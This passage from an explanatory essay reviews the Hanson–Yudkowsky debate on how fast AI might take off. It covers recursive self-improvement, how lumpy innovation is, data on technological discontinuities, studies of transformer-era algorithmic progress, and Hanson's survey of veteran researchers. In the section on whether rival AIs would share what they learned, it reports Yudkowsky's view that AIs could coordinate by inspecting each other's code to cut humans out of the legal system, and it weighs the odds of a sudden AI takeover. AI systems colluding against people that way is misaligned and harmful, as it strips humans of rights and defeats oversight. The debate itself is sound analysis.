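Each gain leads to only a fifth as much further gain, so the process stops. Yudkowsky called this ratio k, a term from nuclear physics for the average number of new fissions each fission causes. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, k reached 1.0006 and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes, but the reaction would have died away if k had been 0.9994.

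Yudkowsky expected an AI either to stall like the compiler or to take off like the reactor. Steady improvement at a pace people could follow would require returns that diminished at just the right rate, which he thought unlikely. He gave EURISKO as another example of stalling. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat built this program in the 1980s, and it could change its own rules of thumb and even its rules for inventing rules. It became champion at a war game, but soon ran out of ways to improve itself.

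He also roughly estimated that an AI that took off at all would probably need either fewer than 10^15 sequential steps or more than 10^19. A two-gigahertz processor, performing two billion steps a second, would take about six days for the first number and about 160 years for the second, so he expected the AI to take "less than a week or more than a century". He treated each power of ten as about equally likely, which is a large assumption. Human AI researchers make progress over months and decades, well inside the range he thought unlikely.

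Hanson compared all this to start-ups whose sales forecasts are flat for a while and then shoot upwards. A founder might find that half of all possible mathematical models of demand predict billions in profit, and ask for a million dollars on the grounds that even a 0.1% chance of a billion is worth that much. Investors would turn her down because they have seen how rarely a million becomes a billion. Economies are also full of loops in which growth in one thing speeds up another. More people means more inventors, and cheaper transport allows bigger factories. But Hanson said these loops usually produce ordinary exponential growth with rare jumps, partly because people pick the easiest improvements first.

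Yudkowsky argued that those loops all ran through unchanged human brains. He asked Hanson to suppose that from 1970 onwards the researchers designing computer chips had been running on the newest chips, and asked whether chips would still have improved on the same schedule. Hanson cited a growth model he had written in 1998 that included computer workers. Yudkowsky objected that its workers became cheaper but never faster. Hanson said that the model's single quantity of labour already combined the number of workers and how fast they thought. Yudkowsky answered with the old joke that nine women can't have a baby in one month. Hanson then allowed that a model could reasonably treat the speed of researchers separately, which was one of the few nearly shared formulations of the problem that the two reached.

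### The chimpanzee and the city

Yudkowsky's main historical evidence was the gap between chimpanzees and people. The two lineages split only a few million years ago and, by his figure, share 95% of their DNA. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and seems to have much the same layout. If better minds became steadily harder to design, he argued, evolution should have needed vastly more time, genes or brain tissue to produce human minds. It didn't, so a small improvement in design near the human level may bring a huge gain in ability. He also imagined an AI spreading to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, whereas brains in the human line took five million years to grow about fivefold.

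He called the evidence for a sharp threshold only a light suggestion, because a few million years is long enough for many separate changes to add up. Hanson thought a fourfold difference in brain size was far too little to rule out diminishing returns. He also argued that humans pulled so far ahead because useful genes can't cross from one species to another, so chimpanzees had no way to copy what had worked. Ideas do spread between people, which has limited the lead of whoever had them first. The genetic barrier explains why the gains stayed with humans, but not why they were so large.

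Yudkowsky also expected much of the progress toward AI to come from a few deep insights. Calculus made many physics problems easy, and an insight into how thinking works might do the same for building minds. Hanson agreed that such insights exist but thought most insights help with only a narrow set of problems. In *Is the City-ularity Near?*, a post from February 2010, he made fun of the idea by applying it to cities. Land in and around New York was worth about $28 trillion in 2006, mostly because of how people have organised themselves there, and nobody deeply understands why it works. In his parody, a genius with a complete theory of cities could build a better one on cheap land, make trillions, use the money to improve the theory and eventually conquer the world. No one worries about this because a good city depends on getting many details right, and Hanson thought the same was true of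 minds.

The parody works as an argument only if minds resemble cities. Yudkowsky drew a comparison with alchemy, where people memorised many recipes until chemists discovered what the recipes had in common. Neither comparison can settle the matter, because each starts from a subject where people already know the answer.

Hanson also considered what would happen if researchers found twenty deep insights in a row, each of which doubled an AI's effectiveness and so helped it find the next. The AI would become 2^20, or about a million, times as effective, which he said would still be nowhere near enough for one project to take over the world. He had looked at AI research and seen the same few designs over and over, with nothing like such a sequence of insights.

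### Architecture, content and Cyc

By the end of the debate, Hanson described the disagreement as one about whether a system's architecture or its content matters more. Architecture is the system's basic design, which is hardest to change without changing everything else. Content is the many smaller pieces that people can add one at a time. If content matters most, AI should improve gradually as many developers add to it, and one project will struggle to get far ahead of the others. If architecture matters most, a small team with the right design might do so.

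Both men used Lenat's later career as evidence. After EURISKO, Lenat concluded that AI programs learned slowly mainly because they had so little knowledge. He started Cyc, a project whose staff wrote common-sense facts into a computer by hand, hoping that it would eventually have enough knowledge to read and learn for itself. Yudkowsky wrote that Lenat was "wasting his life" on it. Hanson replied in a post called *I Heart Cyc* that anyone who admired EURISKO as much as Yudkowsky did should think seriously about the lesson its inventor had drawn.

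Yudkowsky proposed replacing every English name inside a program with a random string of letters to see what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as well as before. He thought Cyc might still count and check some simple logic, but the rest of what it "knew" would be words that meant something only to human readers. He added that nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, even though a chimpanzee's brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc.

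Hanson replied that you couldn't hold a conversation either if someone replaced every word you spoke or heard with a random one. But changing the words that go in and out of Cyc would cut it off from its users, while changing the names inside it would leave its deductions as they were and affect only how much it seemed to understand. Hanson's better reply was that computers already did many things no chimpanzee could, so researchers should develop whatever weak ability might lead to stronger ones. Answering encyclopedia questions might or might not be a good place to start.

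Hanson was firmer about the alternative, calling it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Yudkowsky asked whether a baby wasn't doing something like that. Hanson replied that babies are born with a lot of information about which patterns to look for, and that their parents then direct their attention and tell them things. Yudkowsky said this was much like his own picture of an AI, except that his would start with substantially less built in. Their positions here were closer than their argument over Cyc suggests, since they differed about how much a mind must start with and neither gave an amount.

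People would also have to understand Yudkowsky's architecture. When asked once whether he was using neural networks, which learn from examples in ways their makers can't easily follow, he had answered "emphatically not". He thought not knowing how your AI works was simply bad.

### Would rival AIs share what they learned?

Even if content matters most, one project could pull ahead if others can't use its content. Yudkowsky asked his readers to imagine two AIs seeing an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of an apple and builds further ideas on it, so their thoughts are in effect written in different languages. This makes sharing content hard even when the two run the same code, and much harder when they don't. He observed that in 2008 programmers sometimes used a shared database of examples but almost never bought what another AI had already learned from them, because it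 was easier to start again. An AI would likewise find it much easier to change its own code than to sell the change to a program built differently, so its improvements would stay within its own project.

In *Shared AI Wins*, Hanson answered that new technologies nearly always begin in a confusing variety of forms and then settle on common standards. He argued that academic researchers had little reason to make their systems compatible, because they were rewarded for papers, but that companies with customers would try much harder. People who start from scratch, he added, rarely beat a group that shares its improvements. He also noted that farming and industry had spread widely from where they began, since others could copy them.

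Yudkowsky drew on a young research field and Hanson on mature industries, and each was probably right about his own example. Which view fits AI therefore depends a good deal on whether AI becomes a large commercial business before or after it can improve itself. Yudkowsky conceded that AIs built by the same programmers to the same design might share what they learned, with a fair amount of work.

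Yudkowsky had a further objection, which Hanson found harder to accept. Even if the AIs shared everything, people couldn't install the improvements in their own heads. He compared humans in such an economy to a country that nobody can invest in and that can't adopt new technology. He thought the AIs would have every reason to agree among themselves to cut people out of the legal system. Hanson replied that AIs would need property rights to keep peace with one another and wouldn't want to endanger those rights by seizing human property. Yudkowsky thought they could coordinate far better than people do, partly because they could inspect one another's code. This disagreement is about safety more than speed, but it means that even the gradual, widely shared takeoff Hanson expected would not have reassured Yudkowsky.

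### What each view implied about dates

The debate was mainly about takeoff, and neither side's argument fixes an arrival date, but Hanson did give some estimates. He thought both sides agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, although progress so far didn't strongly suggest the next few decades. He accepted the opinion of most older AI researchers that hand-coded AI was many decades off. Projections of trends at the time put brain emulation two to six decades away, between 2028 and 2068, so he guessed that emulations would come first. Those dates are much earlier than the median of about 2150 he gave later.

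His view of content also implied a long wait for human-level AI. He thought an AI would need a vast stock of common sense, and Cyc, after all that work, had only a small fraction of it.

Yudkowsky's view suggested no particular date, because nobody can predict when an insight will come. When he was younger he had used trends in computing power to estimate when machines would match the brain, but he now made only qualitative predictions. He suspected that an ordinary desktop computer of 2008 could already run a mind roughly as capable as a person's, if anyone knew how to write it. On that view AI might arrive soon or much later, depending on when someone had the right idea. The phrase "the next few decades", which appears more than once as Yudkowsky's forecast, comes from Hanson's summaries of Yudkowsky's position.

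### What they left unsettled

The argument continued for years. According to LessWrong, a live debate on the same themes took place in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, and Hanson wrote another post in 2014. The 2013 volume includes a transcript of the live debate and Hanson's later post *Foom Debate, Again*. The book ends with Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report of about 150 pages on how an AI takeoff would unfold.

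By December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky had found the main question in their debate but had no agreed way to answer it. In his *Wrapping Up* post, Hanson asked how powerful architecture is in AI and how quickly people can find insights into it. Yudkowsky wrote the next day that he had worn himself out on a walk, asking himself why he held his views on almost exactly that question.

Hanson had tested Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to the process of improvement itself matter most, the arrival of human culture should have sped up growth far more than farming or industry did, but the three jumps were about the same size. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson was counting people and goods, whereas his own theory was about how fast a process finds better designs. Hanson asked why anyone should expect the theory to predict a future acceleration if it had no clear connection with past ones.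 Yudkowsky complained that Hanson trusted familiar economic models in a situation they had never covered. Hanson himself saw a chance of between a quarter and a half that his series of growth jumps would not continue.

Yudkowsky named some things that "shouldn't happen" if he was right. A crude self-improving AI would not climb to the level of a very smart human and then stop. Programmers would not be able to push an AI smoothly past that level without an intelligence explosion. The world would not fill with specialised AIs that match people only in their own fields, trade skills with one another and improve together. He attached no dates or probabilities to these predictions.

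During the same weeks, Yudkowsky posted a list of predictions that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had made in 1999 for the years 2000 to 2009, and remarked that so far they weren't looking good. Hanson commented that to score forecasts properly, you need a probability for each one and a rival forecast of the same thing. The debate produced one such pair, on the chance of a sudden AI takeover. Hanson put it at 1% and attributed a figure of 10% to Yudkowsky. If AI arrived without a sudden takeover, someone who had trusted both men equally should then favour Hanson by only 52% to 48%, because the two forecasts would have given that outcome chances of 99% and 90%. A sudden takeover would favour Yudkowsky by ten to one.

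## Many small innovations or a few breakthroughs

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether AI progress would come from many small insights or a few deep ones, mainly because the answer affects whether one project could pull far ahead. It also affects how much anyone can say about when human-level AI will arrive. If it requires only one great discovery, someone might make that discovery next year, but if it requires thousands of modest improvements and most are still missing, it can't arrive that soon.

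Hanson calls this issue lumpiness, meaning how far total progress comes from a few large innovations as opposed to many small ones.

### How the size of the steps affects the date

In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson compared two extreme cases in which human-level AI is two centuries away on average. If everything depends on one discovery, human-level AI has a 1 in 200 chance of arriving each year, including next year. If progress comes only from many small innovations, it will take two centuries, give or take 10%.

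A simple model puts numbers on this. Let N be the number of innovations still missing, all equally important, and let T be the average number of years until the last of them arrives. They arrive at random but at a steady average rate, like calls to an emergency line. The average gap between innovations is T/N years, and with random arrivals of this kind the standard deviation of a gap (roughly how far it typically falls from the average) is also T/N. Variances, which are squared standard deviations, add up over independent gaps, so the whole wait has a variance of N × (T/N)² = T²/N. Its standard deviation is therefore

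T / √N

The table works this out for T = 200. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured N.

| Innovations still missing (N) | Standard deviation of the wait | Chance of arrival within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 years | 14% |
| 2 | 141 years | 3.7% |
| 4 | 100 years | 0.3% |
| 10 | 63 years | About 4 in a million |
| 100 | 20 years | Practically none |
| 1,000 | 6 years | Practically none |

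The 14% is 1 − e^(−30/200). Hanson's "10% less or 10% more" corresponds to about a hundred steps.

The chance of an early arrival falls quickly as the number of insights needed rises. Hanson said in the interview that intelligence could be simple if it had ten pieces but not if it had 100,000. With an average wait of two centuries, even ten pieces leave almost no chance of arrival within 30 years. So people who expect AI soon because it needs only a few deep insights must also believe that only one or two are missing, or that they arrive much faster than Hanson thinks.

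Forecasters can also learn more from past progress if AI advances in many small steps. If researchers have made a hundred similar innovations in twenty years, a forecaster can estimate their pace to within about 10%. If AI needs only one discovery, the forecaster has no earlier ones to count. The chance of going seventy years without that discovery would be 70% if the average wait were 200 years and 25% if it were 50, so seventy years of failure would favour the longer wait by less than three to one. If AI instead needed a thousand small steps that took 50 years in total on average, researchers would have finished about twenty years ago, so the same record would rule out the 50-year wait.

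### What the model leaves out

The biggest omission is that nobody knows T. A forecaster who expects a thousand small steps might think the wait is probably 200 years, but allow a one-in-five chance that it is only 20. She would then put the chance of human-level AI within 30 years at about 20%, which is higher than the table's figure for a single discovery. Expecting many small steps therefore rules out an early date only if the forecaster already knows roughly what T is.

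Hanson accepted this, telling his interviewers that someone with no idea how close the field was would end up with a fairly random date, even if progress stayed as lumpy as it had always been. But he thought researchers with long and broad experience did have an idea, and that they agreed human-level AI wasn't close, so his argument from lumpiness depends on their reports.

The pace of innovation can also change. If it doubled every fifteen years, two centuries of work at today's pace would take about fifty years. Commenters on Overcoming Bias raised the more extreme case of recursive self-improvement. Someone who appears to be Hanson replied that an advance that sets it off is just a larger lump. That view is consistent, but it means nobody can tell how large a lump is until its consequences have played out.

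Innovations also differ in size, which can help Hanson's side. He pointed out that a big insight usually needs many small ones before it works. Suppose AI needs one great discovery, which might come tomorrow, and also a hundred years of small improvements. The discovery makes AI's arrival date less certain, but AI still can't arrive within 30 years, because the small improvements alone take a hundred.

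The model also doesn't account for thresholds, where small gains add up to a sudden practical change. Another commenter gave the example of the first atomic bomb, for which many of the improvements added nothing to the explosive yield on their own but together raised it from zero to 22 kilotons.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains how this happened with crossing the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes then improved steadily in speed and range. When one first crossed the ocean without stopping, in 1919, it went about four times as fast as the fastest liner. This raised the record speed for crossing the Atlantic by as much as centuries of progress at the old rate would have, though no single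 improvement to aeroplanes was nearly that large.

Someone who tracked the range of aeroplanes could have seen this coming. Grace thinks the same was true of intercontinental missiles, which must travel very fast to cross an ocean at all. Someone who tracked only the crossing times of ships would have had no warning. Hanson could also get no warning if he watches AI's share of income, which might stay low until AI crosses some threshold of reliability.

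His account of human origins is similar. He defers to researchers who think our ancestors became modestly better at watching one another, copying movements and controlling their hands and voices, until they could pass on culture. He argues from this that human brains didn't need a new architecture. But his account also means that a set of modest changes once had an enormous effect.

### Hanson's evidence that progress comes in small steps

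In late 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It beat earlier programs without using any of the knowledge people had built up about Go over the centuries. Yudkowsky offered it as evidence that AI progress is lumpy. Hanson replied in a March 2018 post on Overcoming Bias, *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, that one large advance in AI shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how advances vary in size, just as one very large earthquake shouldn't for earthquakes. He said two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence, but didn't say how big they would have to be.

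Yudkowsky had asked on a podcast what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending". Hanson proposed a test based on citations. Larger advances attract more citations, so if machine learning is unusually lumpy, a few of its papers should collect an unusually large share of its citations. Hanson quoted a review in *Science* which found that most disciplines have nearly the same distribution of citations once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. He expected recent machine learning to follow the same pattern, but he did not run the test.

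In the interview he added that mathematics follows the same curve, even though mathematicians think their subject rests on a few powerful results. This seems to weaken his case, because if a field that looks lumpy to its own members has the same citation curve as every other field, the curve may reflect how academics cite one another. According to the passage he quoted from *Science*, papers that already have many citations are more likely to get new ones, which could produce such a curve.

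Hanson added a note to the post about a version of this problem. If citations depended only on an advance's rank within its field, every field would have the same curve however lumpy its progress was. He thought this would be a surprising coincidence and wanted clear evidence for it. He also suggested looking at patent values, which might be a more direct measure.

Some of Hanson's readers objected that the most important work in computing happens inside companies, which have good reasons to keep it secret. Hanson apparently replied that people who called recent progress lumpy were pointing to published results, so published results were enough to test the claim. This was a good answer in 2018, but it works less well for a period in which companies keep many of their training methods secret.

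He also recalled a graph of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps made up only a small part of the total improvement. He argued that most of the value of what people learn, at school or at work, comes from many specific tools, and little comes from the most general ones. If intelligence is also a large set of tools, each useful for some things, improvements to it should mostly be small.

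Hanson saw little reason to think that intelligence is fundamentally simple. He granted that if it were, it would follow that AI researchers have found only small innovations because they haven't yet reached what he called "the mother lode". He suspected that people get the idea that intelligence is simple from admiring great mathematicians, whose work makes it look like a few elegant principles.

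During his own years in AI, researchers drew box diagrams of their systems' architectures, but he thought the good systems were good mainly because somebody had done a lot of work on them. He wanted experiments that varied the architecture and the effort separately, and he said the results could change his mind. A 10% improvement from a better architecture would hardly affect when AI arrived, but a hundredfold improvement might let one team suddenly leave the others behind.

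In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a February 2019 post, Hanson distinguished the lumpiness of innovations from the lumpiness of tasks. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that advanced AI might consist of many narrow services, such as translation or software testing, from different suppliers. The AI researcher Rohin Shah doubted that this would last, arguing that in deep learning, a single system trained on the whole problem usually beats one assembled from designed parts. Hanson compared such expectations to Marx's prediction that a few giant firms would take over the economy, and said that even the best learning systems contained a lot of structure. His post is mainly about who would control AI. But if one system can learn a thousand tasks at once, employers could face a sudden change even if every innovation behind the system was small.

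### Sudden jumps in past technologies

Hanson drew his locomotive example from memory, while AI Impacts searched for examples systematically. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020) examined 38 measures of progress in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs. It defined a discontinuity as progress that arrived at least ten years earlier than the previous trend implied.

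For example, suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new machine reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump counts as 95 years. The researchers called jumps of at least 100 years "large", and they called a jump "robust" if they judged it to be well outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

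| What AI Impacts counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Trends with a jump of at least ten years | 20 |
| Trends with a large and robust jump | 12 |
| All jumps of at least ten years | 88 |
| Large and robust jumps | 14 |
| Separate events behind all the jumps | 63 |
| Separate events behind the large and robust jumps | 10 |

The ten events were the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

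On average, large and robust jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend. This supports Hanson's claim that most progress comes in smaller steps. The true share is probably lower, because the researchers chose trends they thought might contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately checked 50 technologies and found big discontinuities in 12. Its author guessed that perhaps four would count as large and robust by AI Impacts' standard, and thought even that might be too high. That would be 8% of technologies, compared with 32% of AI Impacts' trends.

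Whether something counts as a jump can depend on which trend the researcher fits to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any previous ship, which puts it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been growing faster than exponentially. If that is the right trend to compare it with, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

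Jumps were also much more common in measures of a product's features than in measures of its performance. The 16 trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, accounted for 73 of the 88 jumps. The six trends that came closest to measuring how well a product does its main job had two, and neither was large. An engineer can build an extremely large ship by sacrificing everything else. The *Great Eastern* was such a ship, and its owners couldn't fill it. Human-level AI requires overall performance across many tasks, so the lower rate of jumps in the performance trends seems the better guide to it.

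Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a jump. This counts against using a steady rate in the arrival model. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace concluded that a jump makes further fast progress more likely, though she called this a quick observation that needed checking. Hanson's earthquake comparison leaves out the possibility that a large advance can be a sign that the pace has changed, even if it is weak evidence about the sizes of advances in general.

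Only two of the trends were about AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. The ratings of chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that set off the boom in deep learning, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls the arguments that AI would be an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

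### Was the transformer one large step?

Nearly all current language models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. It might count as a breakthrough, or as one of many improvements to models, training data and hardware. Researchers have tried to settle the question by measuring how much training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) each innovation saves. If a new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute, its gain is tenfold.

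*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, compared 103 transformers with 127 models of other designs. Algorithms had become about 20,000 times more efficient over nine years, and the transformer accounted for a sevenfold gain. Because gains multiply, its share of the total comes from logarithms:

log 7 / log 20,000 ≈ 20%

That is nearly two years of normal progress, so the transformer was important but far from dominant. The paper said the figure could be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use more compute effectively.

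Later experiments suggest that it did. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most of the innovations saved less than half the compute. They also trained transformers and LSTMs, the main earlier design for language, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about eightfold to 29-fold within the experiments. The table shows their estimate of the gains between 2012 and 2023, extrapolated to the compute developers used in 2023.

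| Innovation | Gain | Share of total, by logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

The transformer's estimated share rose from a fifth to nearly three-quarters, mainly because Gundlach and colleagues let its advantage grow with compute. They describe progress as long periods of small refinements separated by rare changes of architecture. That is much closer to Yudkowsky's view than to Hanson's, and the 352-fold effect is well above the hundredfold effect that Hanson said would matter.

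But the 352 figure is extrapolated from very small models, with at most 29 million adjustable numbers, and it is sensitive to how fast LSTMs improve with size. Ho discussed an earlier version of the paper in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an article from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Ho thought the idea plausible but objected that the estimate extrapolated the results across five orders of magnitude of compute.

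Even if the figure is right, the gain didn't arrive all at once. At the amounts of compute in use in 2017, the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold, and it kept growing because developers increased their training compute about fourfold a year. A single large discovery would therefore show up as years of fairly smooth improvement in performance. Hanson mentioned a similar case in the interview. A blogger had found that AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, was far ahead of the trend in Go programs by date, but on trend after adjusting for its computing power.

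Other researchers think better data explains more of the progress than better algorithms do. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) made this case, and Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained small models using public methods and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better models a 3.7-fold gain, so data accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement on a logarithmic scale.

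This seems to favor many small steps, since the data improved through better ways of collecting and filtering web pages. But Patel and Han started from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the biggest change of architecture. The two sets of experiments agree fairly well about the years after 2017, when changes to the models themselves brought only modest savings. Patel and Han also caution that such changes mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which a test on small models can't show.

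Whether one company can keep a breakthrough to itself is a separate question. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) divided improvements in test scores into those from larger training runs, those from advances that all developers shared, and those from methods particular to one firm. Among small, efficient models, the shared and private methods contributed about equally to reducing the compute needed. So ideas spread, as Hanson expected, but firms also keep a good deal of what they learn to themselves.

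None of these studies counts the innovations still missing, the N in the arrival model. They also cast doubt on the model's assumption of a steady rate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated that the compute needed to match a given level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. The usual estimate for 2012 to 2023 is about threefold a year, but unlike the later figure, it excludes improvements made after a model's initial training. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes the transformer-like pattern, in which gains grow with compute, as weak evidence against projecting past algorithmic progress forward at all.

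That pattern also makes large innovations hard to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could bring little improvement in a small experiment, or even make a small model worse, and still bring large gains at a scale nobody has yet tried. Researchers could therefore have already published the next large innovation without anyone noticing.

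## Asking veteran researchers how far AI had come

A forecaster needs to know how much work remains before human-level AI and how fast researchers are doing it, whether progress comes in many small steps or a few large ones. Hanson thought people who had spent decades in the field had a fair idea, and in August 2012 he started asking them.

Hanson had just been to a conference on uncertainty in AI, the branch he had worked in as a young man. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges found 26.7% of its sentences true, and thought 7.9% described something important in the video. He called this "actually pretty impressive" for such a hard problem.

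He then guessed that his own area had covered 5–10% of the distance from where it stood twenty years earlier to human ability, without noticeably speeding up. He thought progress had slowed over the past thirty years, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book on probability in AI had been such a big advance. A few others at the conference who had twenty years in the field roughly agreed. Hanson began asking veterans of other subfields the same questions and added their answers to his blog post until September 2017.

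### The answers

Hanson asked each person what share of the way to human-level ability their subfield had covered in the last twenty years, and he usually also asked whether progress had sped up. This is now called a fractional-progress survey. In the post, he also required that the subfield be one people already recognised twenty years earlier. Choosing subfields in hindsight because they had gone well would make AI's progress look too fast.

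The last column of the table, calculated from each answer, gives the number of years left from the date of that answer if the subfield keeps to its average pace.

| Year | Respondent | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson and a few conference attendees | Probability in AI | 5–10% | None | 180 to 380 |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | None | 380 |
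| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given | Over 1,980 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given | 80 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level 20 years ago | Not given | None |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
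| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | Not given | 380 |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years | 380 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | At human level 20 years ago, now beyond it | Not given | None |
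| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years | 180 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years | 380 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 3,980 |

Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave no percentage but told Hanson in 2014 that he agreed with Cardie and Faltings. He said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years. Search programs were far better than people at finding relevant pages, he said, but programs still had a long way to go in answering deeper questions.

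### From a percentage to a date

If a subfield covers a share f of the distance in t years and keeps the same pace, the whole distance takes t/f years. Since t of those years have already passed, the time left is

t/f − t

At a constant pace, a field that covered 5% of the distance to human-level AI in twenty years would need another 380 years (20/0.05 − 20) to cover the rest. A field that covered 10% would need another 180. The totals, 400 and 200 years, match the two to four centuries Hanson has given elsewhere for designed AI. The 2012 post gave a less exact wait of a century or more.

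AI Impacts later did the calculation for the whole sample. *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI), whose main author was Bergal, gives a median of 372 years from 2020, or the year 2392. Mitchell's answer implies the same year, since he gave 380 years from 2012.

The median looks more precise than it is. Most of the answers were either 5% or 10%, and few people could confidently say which was right for their subfield. If the conference group counts as one answer of 7.5%, and the two answers that put constraint satisfaction past human level count as no wait, Mitchell's answer is the middle one of fifteen. If just two of the five people who said 5% had said 10%, the median would have dropped to about 176 years.

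The average wait also depends on whether the shares are averaged before or after they are converted to years. The mean of the thirteen shares still short of human level is about 6.5%, which implies a wait of roughly 290 years. Converting each share to years first gives a mean of about 820, because the answers from Hall, Dollar and Husfeldt each add thousands of years to the total. A median avoids this problem but ignores how slow the slowest subfields are, and those may be the ones that delay human-level AI.

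### Which subfields have to finish

AI Impacts turned these answers into a date for human-level AI by assuming it would arrive when the median subfield reached human level. Human-level AI is usually defined as AI that can do roughly every task, so one could argue that it would arrive only when the slowest subfield reached human level. Husfeldt's answer implies that this would happen in about the year 6000. Cardie's answer, the fastest among subfields that hadn't already reached human level, implies that language would do so in 2093.

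*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) questions whether any particular share of subfields is the right threshold for human-level AI. Some subfields are outcomes, such as speech recognition, while others are methods, such as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. If one or two methods turned out to work for nearly everything, AI could reach human level while most other methods were still far from it. AI Impacts also pointed out that some subfields important to human-level AI might not exist yet. Hanson's rule about old subfields keeps people from choosing successful subfields in hindsight, but it also leaves out new ones that turn out to matter.

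"Human level" is a vague standard even within one subfield. Constraint satisfaction means finding choices that obey a set of rules, such as a school timetable with no clashes. Faltings and Kautz said computers had reached human level at this at least twenty years earlier. Rossi, an expert in the closely related field of constraint reasoning, said 10% and thought progress was slowing. They can hardly have disagreed that much about what the programs could do, so they probably had different tasks in mind. A computer easily beats a person at solving a timetable once somebody has written down the rules, but working out the rules from a conversation with the head teacher is much harder.

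Distance to human-level performance also has no natural unit. Suppose a speech program's error rate falls from 40% to 20% in twenty years, and people make errors 5% of the time. In percentage points, the program has covered 20 of the 35 points between it and people, or 57% of the distance, and at the same pace the rest would take 15 years. If we count halvings instead, it has completed one of the three needed to get from 40% to 5%, or a third of the distance, and the rest would take 40 years. Hanson let his respondents choose their own measure, and they may well have chosen different ones.

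### Who answered

Hanson asked people he met at conferences, workshops and private meetings, some of whom had just heard him give a talk. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, wondered whether he "somehow inspires modesty or agreement in his audience", because he asked in conversation and the answers matched his own view. He had also published his guess of 5–10% before most of them replied.

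A few respondents don't fit the question well. Meese studies early vision in humans, so his 5% may describe progress in understanding sight more than in building machines that see. Boden wrote a well-known book on AI in 1977, but she didn't answer for a particular subfield.

Researchers with twenty years' experience can remember where their subfield started and have seen earlier excitement come and go. But asking only them may bias the sample toward slow subfields, because researchers have less reason to stay in an area once its main problems are solved, though some, such as Faltings and Kautz, do stay.

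### Was progress speeding up?

According to the summary at the top of AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, only one respondent, in the slowest subfield, had seen acceleration. That was correct in December 2014, when AI Impacts first published it and only Dollar had reported acceleration, but it is now out of date. Kelley, Kautz and Legault reported acceleration in 2015 and 2016. Of the nine respondents who answered on this point, four reported acceleration, three no change, and two a slowdown.

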